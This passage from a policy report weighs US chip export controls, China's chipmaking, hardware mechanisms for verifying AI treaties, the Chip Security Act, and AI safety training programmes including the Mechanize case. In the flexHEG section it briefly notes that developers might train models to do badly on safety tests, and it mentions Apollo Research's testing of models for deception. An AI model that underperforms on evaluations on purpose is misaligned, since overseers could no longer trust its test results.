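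*The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, predicts that China's several hundred older lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, will produce millions of high-end processor dies in 2026. Huawei will package them into AI chips. According to Brookings, the developer Zhipu built its GLM-5 model entirely on Chinese chips.

Growth in Chinese chipmaking doesn't show that the controls have failed. Suppose that without controls, Chinese companies would have bought 80 units of foreign computing power and 20 of domestic in a year. If controls cut the foreign purchases to 30 and domestic production rises to 30, the domestic share rises from 20% to 50% while the total falls from 100 units to 60. Chinese AI developers would be worse off that year even though Huawei was selling more. The extra sales would undermine the policy later if they helped Huawei improve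 faster than it otherwise would have.

Broader figures are even harder to interpret. *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties* (Klement, 2026) cites a European Commission finding that China's share of the world chip industry rose by 18% between 2017 and 2023. Most of those years came before the October 2022 rule, and the figure covers every kind of chip. The capacity of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, grew by about 10% in the year to September 2026, but much of that capacity is used for ordinary chips.

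Even without the 2022 rule, China would have tried to replace American chips. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* cites an industry estimate that the Chinese government has committed well over $150 billion to semiconductors for 2014 to 2030. In 2018, according to CSET, a government-run newspaper published a series on technologies that foreign suppliers could cut off. The Asymmetric, a newsletter, attributes the urgency to the ZTE and Huawei episodes, after which Beijing set up a system to protect its technology companies and China's main science funder began an emergency project on choke points. Earlier American restrictions therefore did speed up the drive for self-reliance, but it was well under way by October 2022. Rhodium Group's *China’s Next-Generation Industrial Policy* finds that China met many of its 2025 goals but remained vulnerable in high-end chips despite state support.

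The 2022 rule probably helped Chinese chipmakers mainly by giving them customers. A government can pay for factories, but it can't easily make AI developers use a worse chip when they can buy Nvidia's. Once they couldn't, Huawei gained revenue and buyers who reported faults and adapted their software. The same thing seems to be happening again. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* reports that Chinese chip designers responded to the November 2026 rule by working more closely with Chinese suppliers, though people in the industry also expect some short-term disruption. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls have "clearly accelerated" China's long-standing drive to make its own chips, while making limited progress towards their own goals.

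A ban on chips increases demand for Chinese ones, but how much this matters depends on the equipment controls, which limit how many China can make. The United States and its allies blocked the most advanced lithography machines but left China able to buy and upgrade many older ones. AEI wants to close that gap, the opposite of what ChinaFile recommended in 2022. *Secure Line Readout* (2026), from FDD Action, a group that supports tighter controls, lists fast memory and advanced packaging as difficult problems for China besides lithography, though the United States has little direct leverage over them.

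Huang argues that tighter controls only speed up China's self-reliance, and that selling chips would keep China dependent on American technology. Nvidia would profit from those sales, but Rhodium's figures offer a way to test his argument on its merits. If he is right that strict enforcement makes Chinese production grow fast, the American advantage in 2030 would be fivefold under either strict enforcement with fast Chinese growth or a deal with slow growth. But strict enforcement would still give the United States a much larger advantage in 2027. That earlier advantage matters more if the most dangerous systems arrive within the next two years or so, while Huang's argument is much stronger if they arrive in the 2030s.

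Sales also may not keep China dependent on American chips. Brookings notes that when Trump allowed H200 exports, Beijing put conditions on the imports to protect its own chipmakers. It could do so again whenever cheap American chips threatened Huawei.

### Has anyone spent the lead on caution?

American developers have been ahead since before the controls began, and there is little sign that they used the lead to go more slowly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in 2017 that a race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". By 2024 he was arguing that democracies should gain a clear advantage by scaling up quickly and blocking their adversaries' access to chips. Trump revoked Biden's reporting rule while the chip controls were still in force.

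One explanation is that the United States leads China, but no American company is far ahead of its domestic rivals. OpenAI may be well ahead of DeepSeek, but if it stopped for six months it would fall behind Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In Gan's model, competition among three labs is enough to produce a very dangerous race, even without a foreign competitor. A lead over China makes caution possible only if something else, such as a law or an agreement, slows all the American companies together.

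Rhodium Group describes an argument that Anthropic and others make about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. If this is as dangerous as they think, the United States will need speed limits on frontier development, and it can accept them only if China slows down too. This is the best safety argument for the controls, but it means the benefit still lies in the future. If the speed limits never come, the controls will have helped American companies race with less competition.

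The controls might also have made Chinese AI less safe. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, a developer that has to pay more for compute cuts its safety work along with everything else. The Cairo Review notes that some Chinese models came without the guardrails against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse that companies such as Anthropic consider essential. It also says Anthropic apparently tested DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and did not find them dangerous. Nobody has shown that a chip shortage caused the guardrails to be missing.

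The controls look less likely to have left fewer actors to govern. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* links them to a Chinese shift towards models that need less compute. Chinese developers publish many of these models for anyone to download, and a regulator can't recall them or see who is running them. FDD Action puts the Chinese share of the world's AI use, measured in tokens, at about 1% in 2025 and 30% in 2026. Chinese companies have other reasons to publish their models, such as winning users abroad, so the controls may have had little influence on that choice. But keeping the number of frontier developers small achieves little if thousands of others can run models that are only months behind.

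### Do controls rule out cooperation?

The Cairo Review makes the stronger charge that American policy has blocked progress on international AI safety and "will continue to preclude" it. Any worldwide rules have to include China, which, according to the essay, is unlikely to join while the United States is trying to hold back China's AI industry.

Events in 2026 count against the strong version of this claim. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The November meeting was a harder test, because BIS issued its remote-access rule only days before Trump left to see President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. China's Ministry of Commerce objected to the rule the next day, but the two leaders still discussed AI. Catherine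 Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, and that China's account included a call to keep AI "always under human control".

So governments can talk about AI safety while one of them restricts the other's chips, but the talks have not yet produced much. Trump gave no details of the guardrails. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the meeting. The two sides might have gone further without the controls, but China may also have been willing to talk partly because it was behind and wanted them eased. Neither government has published anything that settles the question.

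The controls may do more damage to cooperation between researchers than between presidents. The Cairo Review essay says that blacklisting Chinese AI organisations has made it harder for them to attend international conferences. American and Chinese researchers would have to meet to work out how to test models and verify an agreement. The essay suggests building trust by easing controls on chips used to run models rather than train them. That concession looks larger now than it did in 2025, because developers use the same kinds of chips to run large groups of agents.

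Critics most fear that the controls could contribute to a war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's best AI chips. The Cairo Review argues that if Beijing believed American companies were about to build superintelligence with those chips, it might act against the island when it otherwise wouldn't. Controls make this more likely if they convince Beijing that it can't catch up. No one can reliably estimate the risk, but even a small increase in the chance of a war between nuclear powers could outweigh the benefit of several extra months for safety work. Supporters reply that Beijing had its own reasons to want Taiwan long before 2022, and that a China with equal access to chips could still start a war and would be better armed for it.

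## Can AI chips be built so that rules about them can be checked?

An export licence names a chip's buyer, but a smuggler can move the chip to another country within a few weeks. Tracing it means following sales through many companies and countries. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, BIS has so few resources for this that cracking down on smuggling has been almost impossible. Inspectors under an AI treaty would have a harder job, because they would need to know what the chips were computing as well as where they were. Some engineers think chipmakers could build chips that help inspectors determine both.

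### Timing a chip's reply

*Location verification* works out roughly where a chip is from how quickly it replies to a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a *private key*, a secret code stored inside it, and sends back the result. The server checks the signature to confirm which chip replied. Because the number was random, nobody could have prepared the reply in advance. The server also measures how long the exchange took, which limits how far away the chip can be:

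greatest distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled for at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km. It is probably much closer, since cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to sign. A cautious inspector would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second, which raises the limit to 1,500 km.

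That is precise enough to rule out some locations. The Chinese mainland is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that replies to a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds can't be there. A reply that takes 40 milliseconds proves much less, because the chip could be up to 4,000 km away by fibre, which includes Shanghai, or in Singapore on a bad connection.

Using several servers narrows the area, because the chip has to be within range of all of them. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. Reaching that accuracy would require a server close enough to get a reply in about a third of a millisecond. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and that setting up and running the system would cost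 less than $1 million over several years. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips.

All of this depends on the private key staying inside the chip, and Scher and Thiergart consider protecting it the main security problem. Even if the key is safe, the check only shows that the chip was near the server at that moment. It doesn't show what the chip is computing or who is using it, so it wouldn't reveal that a customer in China was renting a chip in Malaysia. A chip that doesn't reply may have been smuggled or just switched off, so somebody has to go and look. The check also can't detect chips made without the feature.

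### Checking what a chip is doing

The flexHEG, the secure processor and casing that donors funded in 2024, is meant to show how a chip is being used. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe the design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a report for ARIA, a British government research agency. They would seal the AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a second chip, the *guarantee processor*. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could record it, sign the record and encrypt it.

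The encryption matters because developers don't want competitors to see their methods, and governments don't want foreign inspectors to read their code. Guarantee processors on thousands of chips could combine their records into one signed statement, such as that training a model took fewer than a certain number of operations. The inspector would learn that the statement is true but not the exact number or anything else about the model.

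If somebody tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the private key, so the chip can no longer sign anything. The designers could also have the circuit blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the chip.

Petrie and colleagues list many possible uses. A developer could prove that it ran a safety test on a particular model and report the score without handing over the model. It could let a foreign government run the model on approved chips while preventing that government from copying it or removing its safeguards. The chips could also enforce rules, for instance by halting a large training run that lacks a valid licence. The safety tests may be the weak point, because nobody can yet reliably tell whether a developer has trained its model to do badly on them.

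Checking a treaty limit also requires proof that no forbidden training run took place. Scher and Thiergart describe *compute accounting*, in which a data centre documents its chips' work and shows that they had too little time left for such a run. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁵ operations. In 30 days, 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second can do about 10²⁵ operations. If verified records cover 95% of that, the rest is at most about 5 × 10²³ operations, a twentieth of the limit. However, 20 such data centres together, or one over 20 months, would have enough unexplained computing for a forbidden run, so inspectors would have to add up the gaps across sites and over time.

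### How ready are these mechanisms?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated 20 mechanisms in April 2026. A mechanism rated "near-term" still needs engineering work but no new basic research. One rated "needs research" is plausible but has no working prototype.

| Mechanism | What it would do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits by inspectors | Confirm how many chips a data centre has | Usable now |
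| Location checks in software | Show roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
| Location checks in tamper-resistant hardware | Do the same when the owner is determined to cheat | Needs research |
| Operation counters on the chip | Measure how much computing a chip has done | Needs research |
| flexHEG records | Prove claims about a training run | Needs research |
| Off-switches tied to a licence | Stop a chip when its licence runs out | Needs research |
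| Joint approval by several governments | Block a training run unless the required governments sign | Speculative |

The review cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop mechanisms such as on-chip counters, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If the companies had begun in April 2026, a treaty could have relied on the counters starting between late 2031 and 2034. Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful in November 2024, when they thought engineers could design and test one version of flexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Two years later there is still little sign of a finished device, although donors have spent only a few million dollars, which is very little for a hardware project. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones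 to compromise on security.

The hardware need not take up much of a chip. One design for an off-switch spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use about half a percent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. The effect of flexHEG on performance is less clear. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published answer to how much a chip would slow down if all its traffic had to pass through one processor. Chipmakers will want to know that before they agree to build such a chip, since customers pay for speed.

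A treaty signed in the next year or two would therefore rely mostly on inspectors, who could count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside, fast enough to answer users' questions but too slow for a large training run. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. But the limit will become less useful as developers find ways to train models with less communication between chips.

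### From catching smugglers to checking a treaty

Few governments would pay for hardware to check a treaty years before the treaty exists, so Petrie and colleagues propose a series of steps that each have their own supporters. Chipmakers would first add security features for developers who fear theft and officials who track exports, and governments would later require the best of these features. The features would spread because companies replace their chips every few years. If a crisis then made rival governments want to limit AI training, they could agree on the rules and install them as a software update.

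Demand for security has already led Nvidia to sell chips that encrypt customers' data while they process it, and Amazon to work on encrypting all the traffic between its servers. Export policy has been a less reliable source of pressure. In their April 2025 report, Petrie and colleagues pointed to Biden's AI Diffusion Framework, which would have required strong security at some foreign data centres from 2026, but Trump withdrew it the next month.

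The Chip Security Act is now the main American proposal to require location checks. The text of the bill, in ETO AGORA's *Chip Security Act* (2025), suggests that better detection of smuggling could allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to more countries. A Malaysian data centre might accept a tracking feature if it meant getting the chips sooner.

The bill applies to chips that leave the United States, but a treaty would have to cover the much larger number in American data centres, as well as the chips that China makes for itself. Chipmakers could build the same feature into every chip, including those they sell at home, but American companies would still have to agree to switch it on.

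The location-check feature would also have to measure training. Engineers could reuse the protected key and signed reply it gives an inspector, but they would still have to build the measuring part, and an export official has little reason to pay for it.

### The Chip Security Act, from May 2025 to December 2026

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025. Eight members of the House of Representatives introduced their own version on 15 May (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). One of its leaders was Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed computer chips. Foster told Reuters that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed.

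The House bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to make location verification a condition of exporting advanced AI chips, according to Legis1, a site that follows legislation. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2025) published in August allowed a year and permitted any "feasible and appropriate" technology.

In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed it the same month and called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

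Nvidia, however, may have privately told lawmakers that it could do what the bill required. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays a November interview with MIT Technology Review in which Foster recalled the reaction of Nvidia's representatives as "yeah, of course we can do this", but said they never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. Since Foster is a sponsor of the bill, this account would be weak evidence on its own.

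Nvidia's own actions are better evidence. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that customers can use to monitor their chips and show where they are. The tool uses server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that describes the wider compliance programme as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

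Nvidia, the largest chipmaker, is requiring rough location checks, so it is hard to keep calling them infeasible. The complaint that they are untested was fairer, because a demonstration on some H100s doesn't show how well the checks would work on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners might want to hide them. Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 chips, and it relies on signed reports, which work only on Nvidia's newer chips. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement starts, which models it covers or what happens to a company that refuses.

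By early December the bill was close to becoming law. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) noted that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee and was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, endorsed the three bills on 3 December. The same day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to Scott's committee that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Huang had earlier claimed there was "no evidence" of diversion, according to the CAIS Action Fund, the lobbying arm of an AI safety group. Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill, and Trump has to sign it.

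The bill's wording could determine whether it helps with a treaty. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, says the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring. According to Newsroom America, inspections, company statements or timed signals from the chips could satisfy the draft. If the department accepted inventories and occasional visits, exporters could comply without any new chip feature. That might be enough to catch smugglers, but the law safety funders had won would not give them the technology they wanted.

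Safety groups did some of the work that led to the bill. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne wrote the most detailed study of the timing method while at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported. The fund has also recommended money for the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill. But FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) urged members of Congress to support the bill as a way to stop smuggling, and Foster, a lawmaker with a background in chip design, had been working on the problem. The safety groups may have had more influence on the bill's details or timing than on whether it was introduced.

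### Would China trust it?

China objected to chip tracking before any American law required it. On 23 July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI plan that directed officials to explore location verification. Eight days later, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged *backdoors*, or hidden means of access, in the H20 chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and statements by American experts that tracking and remote shutdown technology was ready.

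Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no evidence that the H20 had one. Chinese officials still discouraged companies from buying it. They may have done so mainly to help Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, using the alleged backdoor as an excuse. Either way, the American debate about tracking gave them a public justification.

A tracking feature could backfire by pushing buyers towards suppliers that leave it out. Other countries might switch too if they thought Washington could watch or disable their data centres. Nobody has measured how many sales this has cost, and the export controls already give Chinese buyers a much stronger reason to look elsewhere.

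Nvidia's stated position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* responds that the group doesn't want these either and that the bill explicitly forbids them. The Action Fund is right about the bill, because timing a chip's signed reply doesn't require a backdoor or give anyone control of the chip.

A Chinese official could still reasonably wonder whether an off-switch would come next. In 2025 Foster was planning rules that would stop unlicensed chips from starting up. According to Newsroom America, Foster now intends to introduce a bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, with a check before the chip can connect. Fleet Intelligence began as a voluntary tool, and within a year Nvidia was making it compulsory for some foreign customers.

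Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, says that the bill is "about winning the AI Arms Race" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*). Promoting the bill this way may help win votes in Congress, but it makes it harder to persuade Chinese negotiators that the feature is neutral, which would be necessary if it were ever to support a treaty with China. In July 2026, when lawmakers moved to put the three bills into the defence bill, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

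Because countries would not trust a device that a rival controlled, Petrie and colleagues propose to publish the whole design so that any government can examine it, and to let all the parties monitor the factories that make the enclosures and processors. They would also keep the circuit that responds to tampering separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger the circuit remotely.

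These are good answers for a device that governments design together, but they don't necessarily apply to a feature that an American company develops to satisfy American export officials. China would need to check that the chips match the published design, which means taking some of them apart, and the United States would need the same access to Chinese chips. The anti-smuggling feature might still give engineers useful experience and working parts. But its history could make a treaty version harder to agree on, and the two governments might find it easier to start again with hardware that neither had used against the other.

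### Who controls the chips afterwards?

Hardware that can check compliance with a treaty could also help a government watch its own citizens or cut off its opponents. This should worry safety funders in particular, because some list extreme concentration of power among the catastrophes they want to prevent.

The designers have a fairly good answer to worries about surveillance. Encryption can keep a chip's records from everyone except the intended recipient, and an inspector may need only a yes-or-no answer. Location checks are also imprecise enough that a government can show a chip is in the right country without revealing which building it is in. Petrie and colleagues expect flexHEG to govern only the most advanced AI. For small users, the only rule might be a limit on how many chips they can connect, and some kinds of work could have permission that nobody can later revoke.

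Deciding who controls the rules is a harder problem. A chip's owner could set them, or a group of governments could. Petrie and colleagues suggest that guarantee processors might have to install an update every three months or so, with a chip shutting down if it missed one. Updates would keep security current and let the rules change as people learn more about the risks. But whoever approves the updates could then shut down a country's chips within a few months by withholding one, even if the tamper circuit is separate.

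Requiring several governments to approve each change would spread the power, but if all of them had to agree, any one could block an urgent security fix. If a majority were enough, China might expect the United States and its allies to outvote it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that many states would not accept one authority being able to disable chips remotely, and that nobody has worked out in detail how to share that authority. It rates joint control of training runs as speculative. No prototype exists, and it is unclear who would choose the governments that sign or what would happen if one of them failed to respond.

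## Where do people trained for AI safety end up?

AI safety work requires people who can design tamper-resistant chips, test new models and draft AI laws. Safety funders expect a shortage of such people, so they pay to train more. Funders have less control over the people they train than over a chip design, because people choose their own jobs and sometimes change their minds about what would make AI safe.

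### What the programmes do

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) pairs new researchers with experienced ones. A fellow spends 10 to 12 weeks on a research project under a mentor, with a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of computing in the summer 2026 round. About 2,200 people applied for that round and about 120 got offers. Fellows who do well can apply for another six to 12 months of funding, for which the recent acceptance rate was roughly 80%, according to MATS's *Summer 2025* page. The fellow is supposed to learn how to do research while the mentor finds out how good the fellow is, so that a safety organisation can hire with some confidence.

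ARENA teaches the engineering that such research requires. Over five weeks in London, participants build language models, study how they work inside, train them by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) and design tests for them. BlueDot Impact runs courses of 25 to 40 hours for people who may know little about the field, and gives grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who leave their jobs to enter it. 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, tries to influence which problem people work on, and ARENA advertises on its job board.

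The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people with technical knowledge in American government offices and think tanks, and has drawn political attacks for it. The hope is that officials will make better rules if they work with people who understand AI. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker credits most concrete progress on the worst AI risks to dozens of people who worked for years out of public view. His examples include chip export controls and the network of government AI safety institutes. If he is right, a few well-placed people can matter more than a large public campaign.

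Some advocates have also tried to make it easier for AI researchers to get American visas. *What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, names Remco Zwetsloot, a co-founder of Horizon, as one of them. It describes visa restrictions as one of many limits on AI progress that safety advocates have worked to remove. Easier visas could help safety organisations hire from abroad and help the United States keep its lead over China. But most AI researchers don't work on safety, so easier visas would probably also help American companies build more capable AI.

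### What the surveys found

Nearly all the outcome data comes from the programmes themselves.

| Data | Who it covers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 | 72 alumni, a 46% response rate | 49% in alignment jobs, 29% in independent alignment research, 1.4% in work on AI capabilities |
| MATS, third quarter of 2025 | 123 alumni who chose to reply, with no response rate | Most at AI safety organisations |
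| ARENA, June 2026 | All 26 people who finished | 6 with safety jobs to go to, 6 in hiring processes, 13 applying or planning to apply, 1 heading for a neighbouring field |
| BlueDot Impact, 2026 | No sample size | 25% in "impactful roles" within six months of a course |

MATS advertises that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups.

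Very few alumni report *capabilities work*, meaning work that makes AI more capable. The 1.4% in the 2024 survey was one person. MATS later disclosed two more, who had replied too late to be included in the statistics. One of the three said they worked on Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the first and largest stage of building a model, and another was working on start-ups intended to improve AI safety.

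The true share of alumni working on capabilities could be higher, because people who have left the field have less reason to answer a survey about it. About 85 alumni did not reply. If one in ten of them worked on capabilities, the share among all alumni would be about 6%.

The 2025 survey is newer but less informative. MATS warns that the people who replied are mostly engaged and successful alumni. The breakdown by cohort covers 106 of them and counts 101 as working at an AI safety organisation and 86 at a "frontier lab", so at least 81 must be in both groups. The written summary gives a lower share at safety organisations, 50% to 80% or more. Both groups could reasonably include someone who tests models for dangerous abilities at Google DeepMind, but also someone who mostly makes them better at programming, and funders can't use the survey to find out how many alumni do each.

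BlueDot's 25% is hard to interpret for a different reason. BlueDot has more than 10,000 alumni, so if the figure held for all of them, about 2,500 would have found impactful roles within six months. But in October 2026 its founder, Dewi Erwan, estimated that only two to three thousand people worldwide were working full time on making AI go well, and BlueDot can't have supplied nearly all of those people. The 25% may describe only recent graduates, include people who already worked in the field, or count many jobs outside it.

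There is less data on government. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) lists the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute among the places its 2025 alumni went, along with Google DeepMind. The list shows that GovAI's programmes can lead to influential jobs, but not how often they do or what alumni achieve in them.

Outside evaluation would help, because the programmes report on themselves to donors who decide whether to renew their grants. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, agrees that a capable independent team would evaluate a programme better than either the programme or its funder. He says AI safety could use an equivalent of the charity evaluator GiveWell. But the evaluators would need to understand AI safety strategy as well as statistics, and such people are scarce enough that grantmakers struggle to hire them.

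### How many would have got there anyway?

ARENA's figures show that people who take a safety job after a course didn't necessarily get it because of the course. All six participants with safety jobs lined up had received their offers before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes, and ARENA credits itself with two of those, calling them "counterfactual placements", which is premature because neither person had been hired. Eight of the 26 participants had worked or done research in AI safety before they arrived.

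The course may still have made them better at their jobs. Participants estimated that learning the same material alone would have taken 9.6 weeks on average, so the course saved them about four and a half weeks each, or a little over two years of one person's time across all 26. The benefit could be larger, because some people would never have finished alone. One participant said the main benefit was structure and motivation rather than speed.

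Kidd thinks MATS should be compared with a world in which junior researchers get a grant, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answers their emails. Some would succeed, so MATS can't claim credit for every alumnus in a safety job. But organisations would find it harder to grow in that world, even with extra money, because nobody would have tested the candidates for them.

To illustrate the calculation, suppose 100 people finish a programme, and afterwards 60 do safety work, 10 do capabilities work and 30 do something else.

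Suppose 30 of the 60 people in safety work would have got there without the programme. Safety organisations can hire only so many people, so some of the other 30 may have taken jobs that equally good candidates would otherwise have filled, which is called *displacement*. If half of them did, the programme has added 15 safety researchers, a quarter of the 60 it might advertise.

The harm needs the same subtractions. If 6 of the 10 capabilities workers would have gone into that work anyway, and 2 of the remaining 4 displaced somebody equally good, the programme has added 2. Let *h* be the harm one of them does, as a multiple of the good that one safety researcher does. Then

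net effect = 15 − 2h.

The programme does good overall unless h is above 7.5. Other assumptions give different limits:

| Assumption | Safety researchers added | Capabilities workers added | The programme does harm if h is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 15 | 2 | 7.5 |
| Only 10 of the 60 would have entered safety anyway | 25 | 2 | 12.5 |
| Capabilities work attracts 20 people instead of 10 | 15 | 4 | 3.75 |
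| 90% of the 30 new safety researchers displace someone | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |

If some trainees would have entered the field anyway, or displace others who would have, the benefit of training shrinks, possibly to zero, but these effects can't make it harmful. Whether training helps or harms overall depends on h, which no survey of alumni measures.

For an ordinary employee, h is probably below 1. Far more people work on capabilities than on safety, so one more capabilities engineer makes less difference than one more safety researcher. If h is below 1, every row of the table is positive.

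However, an average can hide a few people with very large effects. If one of the two capabilities workers did as much harm as 20 safety researchers do good, and the other had an h of 1, the programme's harm would exceed its good by the work of 6 safety researchers. Large effects can also be good. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, took part in MATS. In a quotation that MATS uses to recruit applicants, he says Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without it. The founder of a safety organisation creates jobs instead of competing for them, so displacement matters much less. A programme's overall effect may therefore depend on two or three of its alumni, and readers can learn very little about them from percentages.

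### The Mechanize case

In April 2025 Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left the research group Epoch AI to start a company called Mechanize. Open Philanthropy was one of the main funders of Epoch's data and forecasts. Mechanize's goal, by contrast, "is to fully automate work," Besiroglu said, according to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*.

Mechanize builds imitation workplaces for AI agents, with email, chat, browsers and code editors. An agent attempts a task, gets a reward if it succeeds and a penalty if it fails, and tries again. Besiroglu compared the work to making "a very boring video game". The company began with software development, the skill AI companies most need if they want AI to help build its successors.

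Investors valued Mechanize at $500 million in April 2026, according to 智东西's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026). Dina's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* (2026) reports that by August Google was negotiating a deal worth more than $1.5 billion for the start-up, which had about 35 people. Google wanted to license some of its technology and hire some of its staff (SiliconANGLE, *Google targets AI startup Mechanize’s technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal*, 2026). In September IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) relayed a Business Insider report that Google had completed the deal. Besiroglu had been at Google DeepMind since August.

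Critics in the AI safety community were angry from launch day. Safety donors had paid the founders while they built their expertise and reputations, and the founders were now using both to speed up AI. Some critics also blamed Epoch's ordinary work, because benchmarks that help forecasters by showing what AI still can't do also give developers a target.

The founders disagreed that faster automation was bad. They expected it to create enormous wealth, and they had publicly doubted the usual arguments about AI risk well before they left. According to Fortune, Besiroglu responded to worries about jobs by saying that wages could rise because people would be more valuable in roles AI can't perform, and that where wages did fall, people would still have income from sources such as rents, dividends and welfare. His response doesn't address concerns about losing control of AI.

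Their defenders added that Epoch had never been a safety campaign. Its funders paid for research on where AI was heading and received it, and nobody has identified a promise that the founders broke. Advocates on every side of the debate used the research.

A funder could have foreseen this type of risk, though hardly Mechanize itself. People who know exactly what AI can't yet do are valuable to anyone who wants to make it more capable, and three of Epoch's best-known researchers had said in public that they weren't very worried. A funder could have asked key staff about their plans, or given shorter grants so that it could reconsider if their views changed. But short grants make it hard to hire, and a rule against sceptics would have damaged the research, because forecasts are more credible when they come from people who disagree about the danger. Coefficient Giving has since renewed its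 funding, which suggests it still considers Epoch's work worth the risk.

The size of the harm, if any, is unclear. Google's interest shows that Mechanize had more to offer than a grand mission statement. But other companies also build training environments, and the three founders might have gone into industry without working at Epoch. Google was also trying to catch up in AI coding, so the deal may have done more to narrow the gap between competitors than to advance the most capable systems. Narrowing the gap could still be harmful, because in several of the racing models described earlier, close competitors take more risks.

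### Should safety researchers work at frontier AI companies?

Mechanize is unusual because its founders openly wanted faster automation. Many more people join frontier AI companies intending to make AI safer, and people in the field have argued for years about whether they succeed.

Some safety work is difficult to do outside AI companies. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that the companies separate safety research from building its results into products. An engineer doing the second job might have to make a model refuse dangerous requests without making it worse at programming or following instructions. People can't study this work outside the companies, which mostly fill these jobs from their existing engineers. Insiders can also examine models before release and may be able to delay it. If everyone who worried about AI refused to work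 there, people who worried less would make those decisions.

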